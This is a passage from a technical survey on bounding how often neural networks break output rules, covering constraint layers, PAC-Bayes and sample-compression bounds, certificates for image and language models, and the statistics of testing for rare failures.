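With the violation rate fixed at zero, we only need to bound the prediction error. If the outputs are numerical and the allowed values form a convex set, projecting onto that set never increases the error. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The rule that a patient's ten-year diabetes risk must be at least as high as the five-year risk defines such a set.

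Let z be the raw output, p the nearest allowed point and y the correct output, which must itself be allowed. The angle at p between the directions to z and y is at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, moving from p a little way towards y would give an allowed point closer to z. Therefore

‖z − y‖² ≥ ‖z − p‖² + ‖p − y‖²

The projection reduces the squared error by at least the square of the distance it moves the output. Suppose a network predicts a five-year risk of 30% and a ten-year risk of 20%. The nearest allowed prediction is 25% for both. If the true risks are 22% and 28%, the sum of squared errors falls from 128 to 18, a drop of 110 compared with the guaranteed 50.

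A projection onto a convex set is also 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never moves two raw outputs further apart. This lets an ordinary Rademacher bound carry over. Measure the error as the distance between the projected output and the correct one, scaled so that it cannot exceed 1. Changing the raw output by some distance then changes this error by at most the same distance. A contraction lemma by Cortes and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues also use, says that applying such a function to the outputs of a class H raises its complexity by a factor of at most √2. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every raw network in H,

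R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2√2·Radₙ(H) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

where f is the raw network followed by the projection, and Radₙ(H) uses one random sign for each number in each output. The complexity term is the same as without the projection. The projection can therefore improve the bound only by lowering the average training error R̂(f), and it does not help if the complexity term already exceeds 1.

### Why labels are harder to repair

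Yes/no labels do not form a convex set, so a repair can add errors, as in the earlier braking example. If the raw output is "pedestrian, not person", the layer has two equally near repairs, adding "person" or removing "pedestrian". Adding "person" raises the number of wrong labels from one to two if the image shows no person, and removing "pedestrian" does the same if it shows a pedestrian.

The Lipschitz property fails as well. If we write the raw scores for "pedestrian" and "person" as a pair, the nearest allowed answer to (0.99, 0) is (0, 0), while the nearest to (1, 0.01) is (1, 1). The raw outputs are about 0.014 apart, but their repairs are 1.41 apart, a hundred times as far. Raw outputs even closer together can still have repairs that far apart, so no fixed constant bounds this ratio, and the contraction lemma does not apply.

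Some guarantees still hold if the correct output is allowed and a solver finds the repair that changes the fewest labels. The solver changes no more labels than were wrong, since correcting them all would also give an allowed output, so the repair at most doubles the number of wrong labels. In the hierarchy of ten labels, the solver would remove a single false "pedestrian" at the bottom instead of adding every label above it.

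The solver's repair cannot lower the share of outputs with every label correct, because a forbidden output already had an error. Since the repair is a fixed function of the input and the raw labels, two networks that give the same raw labels on a sample also give the same repaired labels. Bounds based on the number of raw label patterns therefore still hold after the repair, with the same complexity term.

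### Comparing repairs on artificial tasks

Buleshnyi and colleagues compared these methods on tasks from NeSySy, their generator of artificial rules and data. One method used a solver after training to find the nearest allowed output, and another trained the network through CCN+. A third was the network that predicts labels one at a time and never receives the rules. The table gives each method's change in the share of completely correct outputs, relative to a plain network. With more clauses per label, the rules allow fewer outputs.

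| Clauses per label | CCN+ | Solver repair | Labels one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.0% | +3.9% | +7.5% |
| 3 | 0.0% | +2.9% | +6.2% |
| 4 | −1.6% | +1.6% | +3.1% |

The changes for CCN+ are all small compared with the variation between runs. The gains from solver repair are clearer, but they cannot exceed the plain network's violation rates, given earlier. Comparing the gains with those rates suggests that the nearest allowed output was correct for at most about 40% of violations.

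The way NeSySy creates data may also have given the solver an advantage. One of the generator's options produces the correct outputs by applying the same nearest repair to another network's predictions.

In a separate experiment with two clauses per label, solver repair helped less as training data increased, improving accuracy by 6.1% with 400 examples and by 1.7% with 16,000. With 16,000 examples, CCN+ was 1.3% worse than the plain network. Predicting labels one at a time still improved accuracy by 3.9%, but without any guarantee. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest combining that network with solver repair, but have not yet tested this.

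In a comparison on numerical outputs with two clauses per variable, a layer that corrects one value at a time increased the average error by about 38%, while solver repair reduced it by about 3%. Preparing the layer for more restrictive rules timed out.

### Adding the layer before or after training

Wang and colleagues analyse whether to train through the layer or add it afterwards. They measure error by cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct output. If the rule is always true, removing forbidden outputs lowers the cross-entropy by exactly the average semantic loss. In the driving example, if the image shows a pedestrian, the cross-entropy falls from 0.73 to 0.35, which matches the semantic loss of 0.39 up to rounding.

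Training through the layer therefore minimises the cross-entropy minus the semantic loss, whereas penalty training adds the semantic loss. Probability on forbidden outputs doesn't increase the loss when training through the layer, because the layer removes it. Wang and colleagues prove that the best model trained through the layer is at least as good as the best plain model with the layer added later.

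In practice, training through the layer can give results only slightly better, or even worse, than adding it afterwards. Training through Casper instead of adding it later raised the share of optimal paths on small maps from 78.3% to 78.7%, which is within the variation between runs. In the NeSySy comparison, training through CCN+ gave worse results than adding a solver afterwards, although the two methods also repair outputs differently. Keeping the layer in place after training clearly matters. When Konathala and colleagues trained with Casper and then removed it, only 60.5% of the paths on small maps were valid.

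### Why the complexity can stay the same

The chain of implications described earlier reduced the possible answers for ten labels from 1,024 to 11, but Wang and colleagues prove that constrained inference leaves the complexity of a class of models unchanged. Their version of the layer subtracts a number μ from the score of every forbidden output, which divides its probability by exp(μ) before rescaling. As μ goes to infinity, the probability of every forbidden output goes to zero.

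The layer subtracts the same amounts from every model's scores, so the subtraction does not affect which model best matches the random signs. The subtracted amounts have zero correlation with the signs on average, because each sign is equally likely to be plus or minus. The complexity is therefore the same for any finite μ.

The complexity measures how freely the raw scores can vary, including the scores of forbidden outputs, while the count of 11 describes the final answers. If a rule allowed only one output, every model would give the same answer after strict removal and there would be nothing left to fit, but the raw scores would be as flexible as before.

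A finer calculation accounts for some of this reduction. After strict removal, the scores of forbidden outputs don't affect the result, so we can leave them out before applying the contraction lemma. For the linear model with ten classes and one excluded class, the limit on the complexity falls by 5%, from √(10/n) to √(9/n). If a linear model had a separate set of weights for each of the 1,024 combinations, keeping only 11 would reduce the limit to about a tenth of its original value. For a network that can fit any allowed labelling, the bound is still too loose to be useful.

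### Conflicting rules and the cost of exact answers

A constraint layer cannot work if some input has no allowed output. Engineers can check for this in advance. NeSySy, for instance, uses a solver to check the rules and rejects them if any input has no allowed output.

A set of rules can pass this check and still not be sensible together. The two braking rules in the Casper example allow many outputs, but none that report both a pedestrian ahead and a vehicle close behind. If both are present, the layer has to delete one of them from the report. Casper keeps whichever comes first in the order, so if an engineer put the vehicle first, the system would delete the pedestrian and still have a violation rate of zero. If both facts instead came from reliable sensors as inputs, no output would be allowed and the check would reveal the conflict.

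Exact answers can also require a lot of computation. Finding the nearest repair avoids the counting that renormalisation requires, but the solver may have to search exponentially many combinations for each new input. Wang and colleagues mention approximate inference as a way to reduce computation during training. At run time, an approximation keeps V(f) at zero only if its final output is guaranteed to be allowed.

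### When the correct output breaks the rule

The rule noise t sets a minimum error for any model that never breaks the rule. Suppose a network breaks the rule on 5% of inputs, and its forbidden answer is correct on one fifth of those. A strict repair, which replaces every forbidden answer with an allowed one, makes these correct answers wrong, and they account for 1% of all inputs. To improve accuracy overall, the repair has to find the right answer on more than a quarter of the remaining violations.

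A finite μ can improve the cross-entropy even when some correct outputs violate the rule. Let V(μ) be the violation rate when the layer uses strength μ, so that V(0) is the raw network's rate. Wang and colleagues show that the improvement in cross-entropy grows with μ at a rate of V(μ) − t. Since V(μ) falls as μ rises, some μ improves the cross-entropy if and only if V(0) > t, that is, if the raw network violates the rule more often than the correct outputs do.

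To find out how much it improves, note that V(μ) is at least V(0)·exp(−μ), because rescaling can only increase the probabilities. Adding up the rate from 0 to μ gives

improvement ≥ V(0)·(1 − exp(−μ)) − μt

The right side is largest at μ = ln(V(0)/t). For a violation rate of 5% and rule noise of 1%, this is ln 5, or about 1.61. The guaranteed improvement is 0.05 × 0.8 − 0.01 × 1.61, or about 0.024, which raises the geometric mean probability of the correct output by 2.4%. The guarantee disappears beyond μ = 4.97. Strict removal makes the cross-entropy infinite because it gives the correct output zero probability on 1% of inputs.

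The actual improvement is greatest where V(μ) = t, if some finite μ achieves this. At that point, the model breaks the rule exactly as often as the correct outputs do, so under a noisy rule it cannot have both the lowest cross-entropy and a violation rate of zero. The layer may also bring no improvement after penalty training. If the class contains a model that never breaks the rule and t is 1%, a penalty weight of 100 or more keeps the ideal model's violation rate at or below 1%. Adding the layer then cannot lower that model's cross-entropy.

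The change in the risk R(f), the average probability given to wrong outputs, depends on how much probability the network gives to the correct output on inputs where it breaks the rule. Comparing V(0) with t is not enough to determine this change. If the network is almost certain of a forbidden and wrong output, the correct one may have so little probability that a modest μ hardly raises it.

Published accuracy figures can leave out the errors that a noisy rule causes. Goyal and colleagues deliberately kept training examples that broke the rules, but they measured DeepSaDe's accuracy only on examples whose correct output obeyed the rules.

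## Bounding the violation rate from the training data

When engineers can't use a constraint layer, they need an upper limit on how often the network breaks the rule. Several families of bounds compute this limit from the training scenes, so the network can learn from every scene instead of having some set aside for testing.

As with the earlier bounds, a theorem about misclassified images also holds for broken rules.

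### Bounds that cover every network

A uniform bound holds for every network that training could return, so it has to allow for the worst of them. Its complexity term usually depends on either the number of weights or their magnitude.

*Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (Nong and Ledent, 2026) gives the leading term of recent parameter-counting bounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, as √(LW/n), where L is the number of layers, W the number of weights and n the number of training examples. For a network with ten layers and ten million weights, this term is 10,000% with 10,000 training scenes and 1,000% with a million.

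Norm-based bounds instead depend on how much each layer can amplify its input. The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. These bounds typically grow with the product of the spectral norms, which is 1,024 for ten layers with a norm of 2 each and about 117 for fifty layers with a norm of 1.1 each.

These bounds also need a margin γ, because a tiny change in a score can break a rule that the network was obeying. If the network gives "pedestrian" 0.49 and "person" 0.30, its answers at a threshold of 0.5 obey "pedestrian implies person", but a pedestrian score slightly above 0.5 would break the rule. The bound counts such a scene as a partial violation. A smaller γ makes the complexity term larger.

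Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, computed a norm-based bound for two ordinary image networks. One classified handwritten digits from MNIST and had a test error of 0.5%, but the bound was about 3 × 10⁸%. The other classified small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes and had a test error of 5.8%, with a bound of about 4 × 10²¹%. Bazinet and colleagues attribute the size of these bounds to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which drives up the weight norms.

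### Low rank and missing connections

A weight matrix has low rank if it acts along only a few independent directions, and the matrices in trained networks are often close to low rank. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, split each matrix into a part with a few strong directions and a remainder with many weak ones. They count parameters for the first part, because it has few, and use a norm-based argument for the remainder, because its norm is small. An exponent for each layer sets the balance between the two and can be tuned after training.

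If the rank is exactly r, a square layer of width w counts as about 2wr parameters instead of w². At width 1,000 and rank 10, the count falls from a million to 20,000, which reduces the leading term by a factor of about seven.

Nong and Ledent apply the same idea to individual connections by separating a few large weights from many small ones. If most weights are exactly zero, only the non-zero ones count towards the bound. If 1% of the ten million weights are non-zero, the leading term with 10,000 scenes drops from 10,000% to 1,000%. With a million scenes it is 100%, and reducing it to 5% would take 400 million scenes.

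Neither result gives a usable limit on a violation rate. In the MNIST experiments of Ledent and colleagues, wider networks had about the same generalisation gap as narrower ones, and the new bound grew more slowly with width than earlier bounds. But the plots in both papers omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they can be used to compare bounds but not to limit an actual error rate. Both papers also used training methods that encourage the structure in question, so ordinary networks may benefit less. Nong and Ledent acknowledge that their bounds remain vacuous for large, deep networks. They say all uniform bounds share this limitation unless they use a data-dependent prior.

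### PAC-Bayes

A prior is a probability distribution P over networks that the engineer chooses before seeing the sample. In the PAC-Bayes approach, training returns a second distribution Q, the posterior, instead of a single network. Let V̂(Q) and V(Q) be the observed and true violation rates, averaged over networks drawn from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

kl( V̂(Q) ‖ V(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

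The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(f)/P(f)) over networks f drawn from Q. It measures how far training has moved the distribution away from the prior. The small kl compares two rates:

kl(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For any fixed network, exp(n·kl(V̂‖V)) has a mean of at most 2√n over random samples. The prior P does not depend on the sample, so the mean is still at most 2√n after averaging over P. By Markov's inequality, the average over P is therefore below 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof extends this result to Q using the fact that the average of any function under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under P. Because kl is convex, the kl of the two average rates is at most the average kl.

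With no observed violations, the left side is −ln(1 − V(Q)). For 10,000 scenes and 95% confidence, the bound becomes

V(Q) ≤ 1 − exp( −(KL(Q‖P) + 8.3) / 10,000 )

Many papers use a simpler version, which adds √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)) to the observed rate. It is much looser when violations are rare:

| KL(Q‖P) | Limit from kl form | Limit from square-root form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% | 2.0% |
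| 100 | 1.1% | 7.4% |
| 1,000 | 9.6% | 22% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 50% |

The number of weights does not appear in the bound, but it affects how small KL can be. Suppose P and Q both add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every weight, P around the initial weights and Q around the trained ones. Then KL is the squared distance between the two sets of weights, divided by 2s². A KL of 100 allows a total distance of about 14s. If ten million weights all move by the same amount, each can move by only about 0.0045s. A larger s allows the weights to move further for the same KL, but the network then has to satisfy the rule with more noise in its weights.

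The bound covers a randomised network, which draws new weights from Q for every input. If its average violation rate is 1.1%, up to a tenth of the draws could have a rate above 11%, so the bound does not directly cover a single network that a car uses every day.

A majority vote over networks from Q is a deterministic model whose prediction error is at most twice the networks' average. The same guarantee does not hold for rule violations if the networks vote on each label separately. For example, if one network reports a red light, one amber and one green, each obeys the rule that a light shows exactly one colour, but no colour wins a majority, so the vote breaks the rule.

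The prior may also depend on data that are not used to compute the bound. Bazinet and colleagues trained their initial network on 20% of the training images for MNIST and on 60% or 70% for CIFAR-10, then fitted the posterior on other images. The KL was 4.7 for MNIST and 1.6 for CIFAR-10. At 99% confidence, the randomised networks had error bounds of 2.3% and 14.0%, compared with test errors of 0.8% and 11.3%. Because the KL was so small, fitting the posterior can have changed the networks very little, and the images used for the bound served mostly as a test set.

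### Describing a model in few bits

When the candidates are discrete, Q can put all its probability on one model, f. KL(Q‖P) is then −ln P(f), and the guarantee covers that single model. For example, an engineer might try prompts that tell a language model to obey a rule, and choose one that produces no violations on 1,000 examples.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) explains that an uninformative prior can make such a bound vacuous because there are so many possible prompts. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and all 50-token prompts are equally likely, KL is 576 and the limit on the violation rate is 44%. A prior that favours ordinary English might give each token of the chosen prompt a probability of 5%, which would reduce KL to 150 and the limit to about 15%.

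The same argument applies to networks whose weights take a limited set of values. A code that describes the network in C bits corresponds to a prior probability of about 2⁻ᶜ, so KL is about 0.69C. Bazinet and colleagues described the final stage of training of their compressed MNIST network in only about 40 bytes, which corresponds to a KL of about 220, and bounded the network's error at 2.5%. As with their randomised networks, most of the learning had taken place earlier, on separate images.

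### The scenario approach and convexity

Another family of bounds depends on the number of examples that determine the solution. In the scenario approach, which comes from control engineering, an engineer chooses the design that minimises an objective while satisfying one constraint for every sampled scenario. A support constraint is one whose removal would change the solution.

Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved the classical result in 2008 for designs with d adjustable numbers, where the cost and all the constraints are convex. With n scenarios, the probability that the true violation rate exceeds ε is at most the probability of getting fewer than d heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For 10,000 scenarios, the violation rate is therefore at most 0.03% for d = 1, 0.16% for d = 10 and 1.2% for d = 100, each with 95% confidence. The limit for d = 1 matches the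 limit of about 3/n in the one-parameter example from Boero and colleagues.

Convexity guarantees at most d support constraints. Without it, even a design with one adjustable number can depend on every scenario. Suppose the engineer wants the smallest allowed θ between 0 and 1, and each of 100 scenarios rules out a different hundredth of that range. Together they rule out everything below 1, so θ = 1. Removing any one scenario makes its hundredth allowed again, and θ drops to a value there. All 100 constraints are therefore support constraints, which leaves no scenario to test the solution.

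A neural network is not convex in its weights and usually has more weights than there are scenarios. Later work therefore replaces d with k, the number of scenarios that turn out to determine the solution.

The basic argument comes from sample compression, which Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1986. If a model is trained only on a fixed set of k of the n samples, the other n − k act as a test set. A model with a violation rate above ε satisfies the constraint on all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. A union bound extends this to every possible set of k samples and every value of k. For k = 10 and n = 10,000, the resulting upper bound on the violation rate is 0.89%.

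A better bound holds if the selection satisfies a property known as preference. This means that if the procedure selects a set T from the data, it still selects T after any of the other samples are removed. Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, study the best known bound for such procedures. It limits the probability that one new sample, added to T, would change the selection. If the procedure always reacts to a violation, this probability is at least V(f), so the same limit applies to V(f). Their equation for the limit ε can be rewritten as

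nε · P(exactly k heads) / P(more than k heads) = δ

for n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. At 95% confidence and n = 10,000:

| Samples that determine the model | Limit on violation rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.22% |
| 100 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 11% |

Paccagnan and Tirlea prove that preference alone cannot give a better bound of this form. For every n and δ, they construct a selection procedure that exceeds the bound with a probability as close to δ as desired. A better bound would need a further assumption, such as convexity with a known d, which lowers the bound from 0.22% to 0.16% for ten samples.

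### Pick-to-Learn

An ordinary network depends on all its training data, so k would equal n. According to *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025), deep networks had no sample compression scheme until recently. Pick-to-Learn, which Paccagnan and colleagues proposed in 2024, provides one by changing how a network trains.

The procedure in *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) starts with an initial network and an empty training set. It tests the network on all the data, moves the example with the largest loss into the training set, and trains the network on that set. It repeats these steps until the network makes no errors on the remaining examples. The number of examples it has picked by then is k.

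The procedure could certify a rule by picking the scene with the worst violation at each step, but it could then certify a useless network. A network that marks every label as absent obeys both rules of the driving example from the start, so the procedure would stop at k = 0 and give a violation limit of 0.05%. To rule this out, the procedure would have to pick prediction errors as well, and the bound would then limit the probability of either a violation or an error.

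Noisy labels would make k larger, because the sharpest bound allows no errors on the remaining examples. A violation of an output rule doesn't by itself make k larger, since every scene has an allowed output even if its label is wrong.

*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) applies the Pick-to-Learn method to problems such as optimal control and safe synthesis. The method uses all the data both to design a controller and to certify it. The resulting guarantees are similar to a limit on rule violations, because they can concern whether a system stays in a safe region.

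### Certificates for image networks

Useful bounds for neural networks are fairly recent, and many apply to a modified network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) credits Dziugaite and Roy with a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound in 2017 for a randomised three-layer network on MNIST. A later bound for the language model LLaMA2 applies only to a version with weights rounded to two bits.

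Bazinet and colleagues certify an unmodified network f with the help of a second network h, whose error is easier to bound. The networks can differ in error by at most the rate at which their answers differ, so

R(f) ≤ R(h) + P( f and h give different answers )

The last term can be bounded using only unlabelled images that neither network was trained on. The table gives the resulting 99% confidence bounds on the error of f, averaged over five runs. The test errors were 0.5% for MNIST and 5.8% for CIFAR-10.

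| How they bounded the error of h | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Few bits to describe the model | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Pick-to-Learn | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |

The best results come from training h on a random subset, which leaves the other labelled images to use as an ordinary test set. For comparison, Bazinet and colleagues also computed the bound from *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, which divides the input space into regions. That bound was 87% for MNIST and 91% for CIFAR-10, where random guessing has an error of 90%.

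The formula for f and h also holds with violation rates in place of risks, because f can break a rule that h obeys only if their answers differ. But h is unnecessary for an output rule, since a program can count f's violations on the unlabelled images directly. The method would be more useful for world rules, where counting violations requires labels.

### Certificates for language models

An upper bound on a language model's loss can be lower than the loss from random guessing and still be of little use. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. A loss of 14.84 bits is equivalent to guessing among about 29,000 equally likely tokens instead of about 50,000. The measured loss was 7.37 bits, equivalent to about 165 tokens. For Gemma-2B, the bound was 13.60 bits, compared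 with 17.97 for guessing. Both bounds used the larger of two calibration samples, labelled 200k. With the smaller sample, labelled 32k, the GPT-2 bound rose to 20.11 bits, which made it vacuous.

Bazinet and colleagues also bounded the loss of two language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The loss they used is always below 0.18. The upper bound was 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2, and both models had a test loss of about 0.01.

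Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) obtain much stronger results in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion weights, on tasks where a program can check the answer. In their bound, they treat the original model as given and count only the bits needed to describe how training changed it. The model also chooses tokens at random when it answers. Zhu and colleagues represent this randomness as a separate input that does not depend on the weights, so that the usual argument applies.

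Their formula gives a penalty of about 25,000% for 456,000 training prompts if all four billion weights are described at 16 bits each. Describing only a one-kilobyte update reduces the penalty to about nine percentage points. To get an update that small, they first trained a larger one without regard to its size, then trained a very small one to imitate the result and rounded its values to five levels. The bound does not depend on how training found the final update.

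The experiments used 456,285 mathematics problems, 504,885 programming tasks, 438,908 general-knowledge questions and 2,544,390 requests to write database queries. At 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy in all four domains, and 9–51% above that of the original model.

None of these certificates limits how often a network breaks a logical rule. The one from Zhu and colleagues could be the easiest to adapt, because their theorem allows any reward a program can compute. A reward of 1 for an allowed output and 0 for a forbidden one would turn it into a bound on V(f). Their database experiment partly does this by giving 1 for a correct query, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a malformed one. If the guaranteed average reward is B, the model writes malformed queries at most (1 − B)/2 of the time.

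For a rule the model rarely breaks, the kl form would also be much tighter than the square-root form that Zhu and colleagues use. With a one-kilobyte update and no violations on 456,000 prompts, the bound would be about 1.2% instead of 9%.

Certifying a driving network would take far more independent data than ROAD-R's 22 videos. Suppose Pick-to-Learn treated each video as one sample, needed only three of them for training, and ended with no violations or errors in the other 19. The network could still break the rule at least once in up to 40% of new videos.

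## Bounding the violation rate with fresh tests and formal verification

After training, an engineer can run the network on new scenes and count the violations. Because the network was not trained on these scenes, the resulting bound on its violation rate does not depend on its number of weights. If it obeyed the rule throughout 22 new videos, as many as ROAD-R contains, the engineer could conclude with 95% confidence that it would break the rule in at most 13% of further videos. Pick-to-Learn's bound for 22 videos was 40%, but it also used those videos to train the network.

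### A test without violations

Suppose an engineer tests a finished network f on n scenes, drawn independently from the data distribution. As in the one-parameter example from Boero and colleagues, the probability of seeing no violations is at most exp(−n·V(f)). With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, either the test finds a violation or

V(f) ≤ ln(1/δ) / n

If n test scenes produce no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n, or 0.03% for 10,000 scenes. Hoeffding's bound gives 1.2% for the same result, and 17 million scenes without a violation would be needed to bring it down to 0.03%. It is looser because it allows for as much chance variation as a rate near 50% would have, while a rate near zero varies much less.

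If the test finds k violations, the exact upper limit is the rate v that solves

Σ (n choose i)·vⁱ·(1 − v)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i from 0 to k

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer violations in n tests when the true rate is v. At any higher rate, so few violations would have a probability below δ. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson limit. For 10,000 tests and 95% confidence:

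| Violations found | Exact limit | Hoeffding's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.17% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 300 | 3.3% | 4.2% |

The exact limit also applies to a probabilistic model if the engineer draws one output per scene, because the chance that this output breaks the rule, averaged over scenes, is V(f).

Tests of an output rule need no labels, so the engineer can run them on unlabelled footage and keep every labelled scene for training. A PAC-Bayes bound, which needs no separate test scenes, is therefore useful mainly for world rules, whose tests require labels.

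### Testing many rules at once

A driving network might have 200 rules. If an engineer wants a separate upper limit on each rule's violation rate and 95% confidence that all 200 limits hold, the union bound allows each limit an error probability of 0.05/200. A rule with no violations in 10,000 tests then has a limit of ln(4,000)/10,000, or 0.083%. If none of the 200 rules is violated in testing, their limits add up to a 17% limit on the share of scenes where at least one rule fails.

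It is better to treat the 200 rules as a single combined rule, which an output satisfies only if it obeys all of them. If all 10,000 outputs satisfy the combined rule, the limit on its violation rate is 0.03%. This limit also holds for each individual rule, because an output that breaks any one rule also breaks the combined rule.

Separate limits become useful when violations appear. Suppose the network breaks one rule in 100 of the test scenes and never breaks the other 199. The limit for the whole set of rules is then 1.2%, while the separate limits are about 1.4% for the broken rule and still 0.083% for each of the others. The separate limits help if the broken rule is harmless. The engineer must still divide the error probability by 200, even when reporting only a few of the rules, because picking rules for their good results is another form of selection.

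### Reusing the test scenes

The limit of 3/n applies to a network the engineer chose before seeing any test results. If the engineer tests 100 finished networks on the same 10,000 scenes and keeps one with no violations, the union bound raises the limit to ln(100/0.05)/10,000, or 0.076%.

Retraining after a failed test can weaken the guarantee much more. Suppose the engineer tests up to ten versions and stops at the first one without violations. If the engineer learns only that a version failed, each failure leads to one particular next version, so there are at most ten candidates and the limit is 0.053%. If the engineer learns the number of violations, each of the 10,000 possible counts could lead to a different next version, so ten rounds allow for about 10³⁶ versions and the limit rises to 0.86%.

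If the engineer trains on the failed scenes themselves, the guarantee no longer holds. The network could memorise an allowed output for each of the 10,000 test scenes and break the rule everywhere else.

Recording new scenes for every version solves this problem, whatever the engineer learned from earlier tests. But ten attempts still give a bad version ten chances to pass by luck, so the limit remains 0.053%.

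The same difficulty arises with ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the harm from a bad repair has no upper limit. They see a long run without failure as the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program. Retraining a network can change every weight, so test results for the old version may be weak evidence about the new one.

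### The limit for very rare failures

To show that a violation rate is at most one in a million, an engineer needs about three million tests without a violation, and to show that it is at most one in a billion, about three billion. A network that meets the bound can still fail the test. A network with a rate of exactly one in a million would complete three million tests without a violation only 5% of the time, and one with a rate of one in ten million would do so 74% of the time.

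A run of tests without a violation does not guarantee that another run of the same length will be clean. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the probability of failing one task from the probability of completing n tasks in a row without failure. After 10,000 clean tests, the violation rate could still be 0.03%, and the chance of another 10,000 clean tests would then be 5%.

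Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with a Bayesian calculation, which combines the test result with what an observer believed beforehand. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a program run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of another failure-free run of the same length is therefore one half. For civil aircraft, Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. An observer with no prior opinion would need to see a billion failure-free hours to give even odds of another billion.

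A strong prior belief could replace some of the testing, but it needs evidence of its own. If a development method has succeeded in ten projects out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives a probability of 11/12, or 92%, that it will succeed in the next. A scene that is hard for one network is probably hard for another, so combining two separately built systems helps less than it would if their failures were independent. With independent failures, two networks that each failed on one scene in 100,000 would fail together on one scene in ten billion. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs improved reliability much less than independence would imply.

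Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculates how long such tests would take for a flight system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. On average, one failure takes 10¹⁰ hours of operation, which is more than a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Faster tests would help a system that rarely receives an input. If it received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take only 16 days. But flight control systems process ten or more inputs per second. Butler and Finelli add that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

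Output rules avoid this last problem because a program can check them almost instantly. A computer that processed 1,000 scenes per second could test three billion in 35 days. But collecting them would take about 950 years of driving if a car met a new, independent scene every ten seconds, and the conditions would have to match those in later use.

Safety rules in some industries reflect this limit. According to Littlewood and Strigini, guidelines for the British nuclear industry never assumed a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. About 30,000 tests without a failure would support that figure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at safety integrity level 4 (SIL 4) but notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

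### Extrapolating from near misses

When engineers can't run billions of tests, they can try to estimate the rate of rare failures from more common events. An older approach extrapolates from the history of repairs. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the failure rate of a program from which programmers had removed six bugs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs in all to make the program reliable enough for a flight system, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

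Testing a probabilistic network can give more information than a pass or a fail. If the network puts 1% of its probability on forbidden outputs for some scene, that scene is a near miss even when the output drawn is allowed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use near misses to predict harmful answers from language models. For each query, they estimate the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer, which corresponds to v(f, x), the probability of a forbidden output on input x.

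They take the ten queries with the highest p and plot −ln(−ln p) against the logarithm of the share of queries that are at least as risky. They then fit a straight line and extend it to rarer queries. For example, suppose p is at least one in a million for one scene in 100, and at least one in 10,000 for one scene in 1,000. A line through these two points predicts a p of at least 0.2% for one scene in 10,000 and 1.7% for one in 100,000.

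Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest p among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of this kind, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, whereas a 95% upper limit is allowed to be too low at most 5% of the time.

The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data and the test queries come from the same distribution as later ones. It could miss a separate type of failure that is too rare to appear in the test. For example, if a network always broke the rule in one unusual kind of tunnel, and none of the test scenes included one, the near misses from other scenes would not reveal that failure.

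### Directing tests towards failures

Importance sampling draws test scenes from a distribution Q in which dangerous scenes are more common than in the real distribution P. To correct for this, it gives each scene x a weight of P(x)/Q(x) if the scene violates the constraint and zero otherwise. The average weight equals V(f) in expectation.

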